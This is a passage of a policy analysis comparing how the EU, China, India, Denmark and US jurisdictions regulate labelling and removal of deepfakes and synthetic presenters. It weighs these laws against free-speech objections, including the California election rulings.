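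A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. According to a list kept by the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by November 18, including Synthesia, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The list did not include HeyGen, Tavus, or the makers of the three open models in DF26 (Alibaba, Tencent and Lightricks). Providers that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

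### Rules outside the AI Act

Other governments have made different choices about whom to bind and whom to protect.

| Rule | Who has to act | Are invented presenters covered? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Yes, in the Commission's reading | Private use; lighter disclosure for evident art and satire |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Yes | A service may omit the visible label at a user's request if it keeps records |
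| India's IT rules | AI services, platforms and users of large platforms | Yes, if they could pass for real people | Routine editing in good faith |
| Denmark's draft law | Anyone who publishes an imitation | No | Satire, parody and social criticism, within limits |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | No | Applies only to intimate images |
| New York's advertising law | Advertisers | Yes | Advertisements for films and similar works, in some cases |

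China's measures took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, as well as a hidden record in the file. Platforms must look for that record and warn users about content that is, or may be, synthetic. People who post such content must declare it. The measures close the gap that EU rules leave between the provider and the viewer, but they require platforms to inspect everything.

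India amended its IT rules along similar lines in February 2026. The amended rules cover synthetic sound and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, so a convincing invented newsreader needs a label. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. That check is demanding, given how badly detectors did on DF26. The amendment also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order.

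### Denmark's right to one's own likeness

Denmark has instead proposed a copyright bill that would require consent before anyone publishes a realistic digital imitation of a person. The protection would continue for 50 years after the person's death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. In an unofficial translation of the draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025), the protection covers everyone, including foreigners, but the law would not apply in the Faroe Islands or Greenland. The planned start date moved from March 31 to July 1, 2026, and the bill was still a proposal on June 1, according to the IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service.

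The bill's main practical effect would be on removal, because an imitation made without consent would become illegal content that the person shown could report to a platform under the Digital Services Act. That would be more useful to Cole Bennett or David Taylor-Robinson than a label on the fake. The bill would not protect "Anna" and "Jason" as characters, since they are not real people who can give or refuse consent, but the actors on whom Synthesia modelled its avatars might have a claim.

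### American law and the election rulings

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Platforms must have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a report, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. The Act does not cover videos of a fake chief executive or an invented newsreader. Fraud law still applies to people who impersonate executives, as the New York indictment shows.

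Some states have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their likeness against unauthorised use. A New York law, passed in December 2025 and in effect from June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" who don't resemble any identifiable real performer. Few laws are written specifically for invented people, and this one applies only to advertising, not political commentary.

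In August 2025, a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two laws that California had passed in 2024 on deceptive videos about candidates and elections. One required large platforms to remove or label the videos. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other allowed people to sue those who distributed the videos, and he ruled that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. These trial court rulings don't bind judges elsewhere, but the reasoning applies to similar laws in other states.

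### The free-speech objections

The California case began with Christopher Kohls's parody campaign advertisement, which used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her mock herself. California allowed satire if it carried a disclaimer in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls objected that the disclaimer would fill his whole screen. A disclosure rule can suppress a joke without formally banning it, and judges are suspicious of laws that force people to say things.

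Supporters of such laws reply that a label does not remove any content and that a smaller one would not have ruined the joke. The EU follows this approach by requiring a disclosure on "evidently" satirical or artistic works that does not spoil their display or enjoyment. But the Commission excludes works whose nature is unclear to the audience, and much good satire depends on a moment of doubt. The Danish draft has a similar problem. It protects parody unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, so someone has to decide whether a joke about a minister is misinformation.

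Critics also argue that false political speech has legal protection and that the better remedy is for the politician to answer it. But a lawsuit over a fake usually takes longer than an election campaign, and a denial comes too late for a video that appears the night before the vote. This objection to their argument is strongest for impersonation, because a voter who hears a candidate's own voice announce a withdrawal has little reason to look for a correction. It is much weaker for invented presenters, whose opinions are often lawful and whose claims anyone can answer. Banning them would be hard to justify, while requiring a plain label would burden the speaker much less.

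If removal rules penalize a platform for leaving a video up but not for taking it down, the platform will tend to delete too much. India's three-hour limit makes this worse, since a moderator can hardly trace a video's source in that time. Politicians could also use such rules to silence critics by calling genuine recordings fake.

Synthetic presenters can protect free speech. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists used two avatars, "El Pana" and "La Chica", to read the news so that the government could not arrest the presenters. The journalists said openly that the avatars were synthetic, so a label would not have harmed them, but a duty to reveal who made the videos could have put them in prison. The Commission's guidelines take account of this danger, at least for hidden marks, which should record that a video is synthetic without processing information about its creator.
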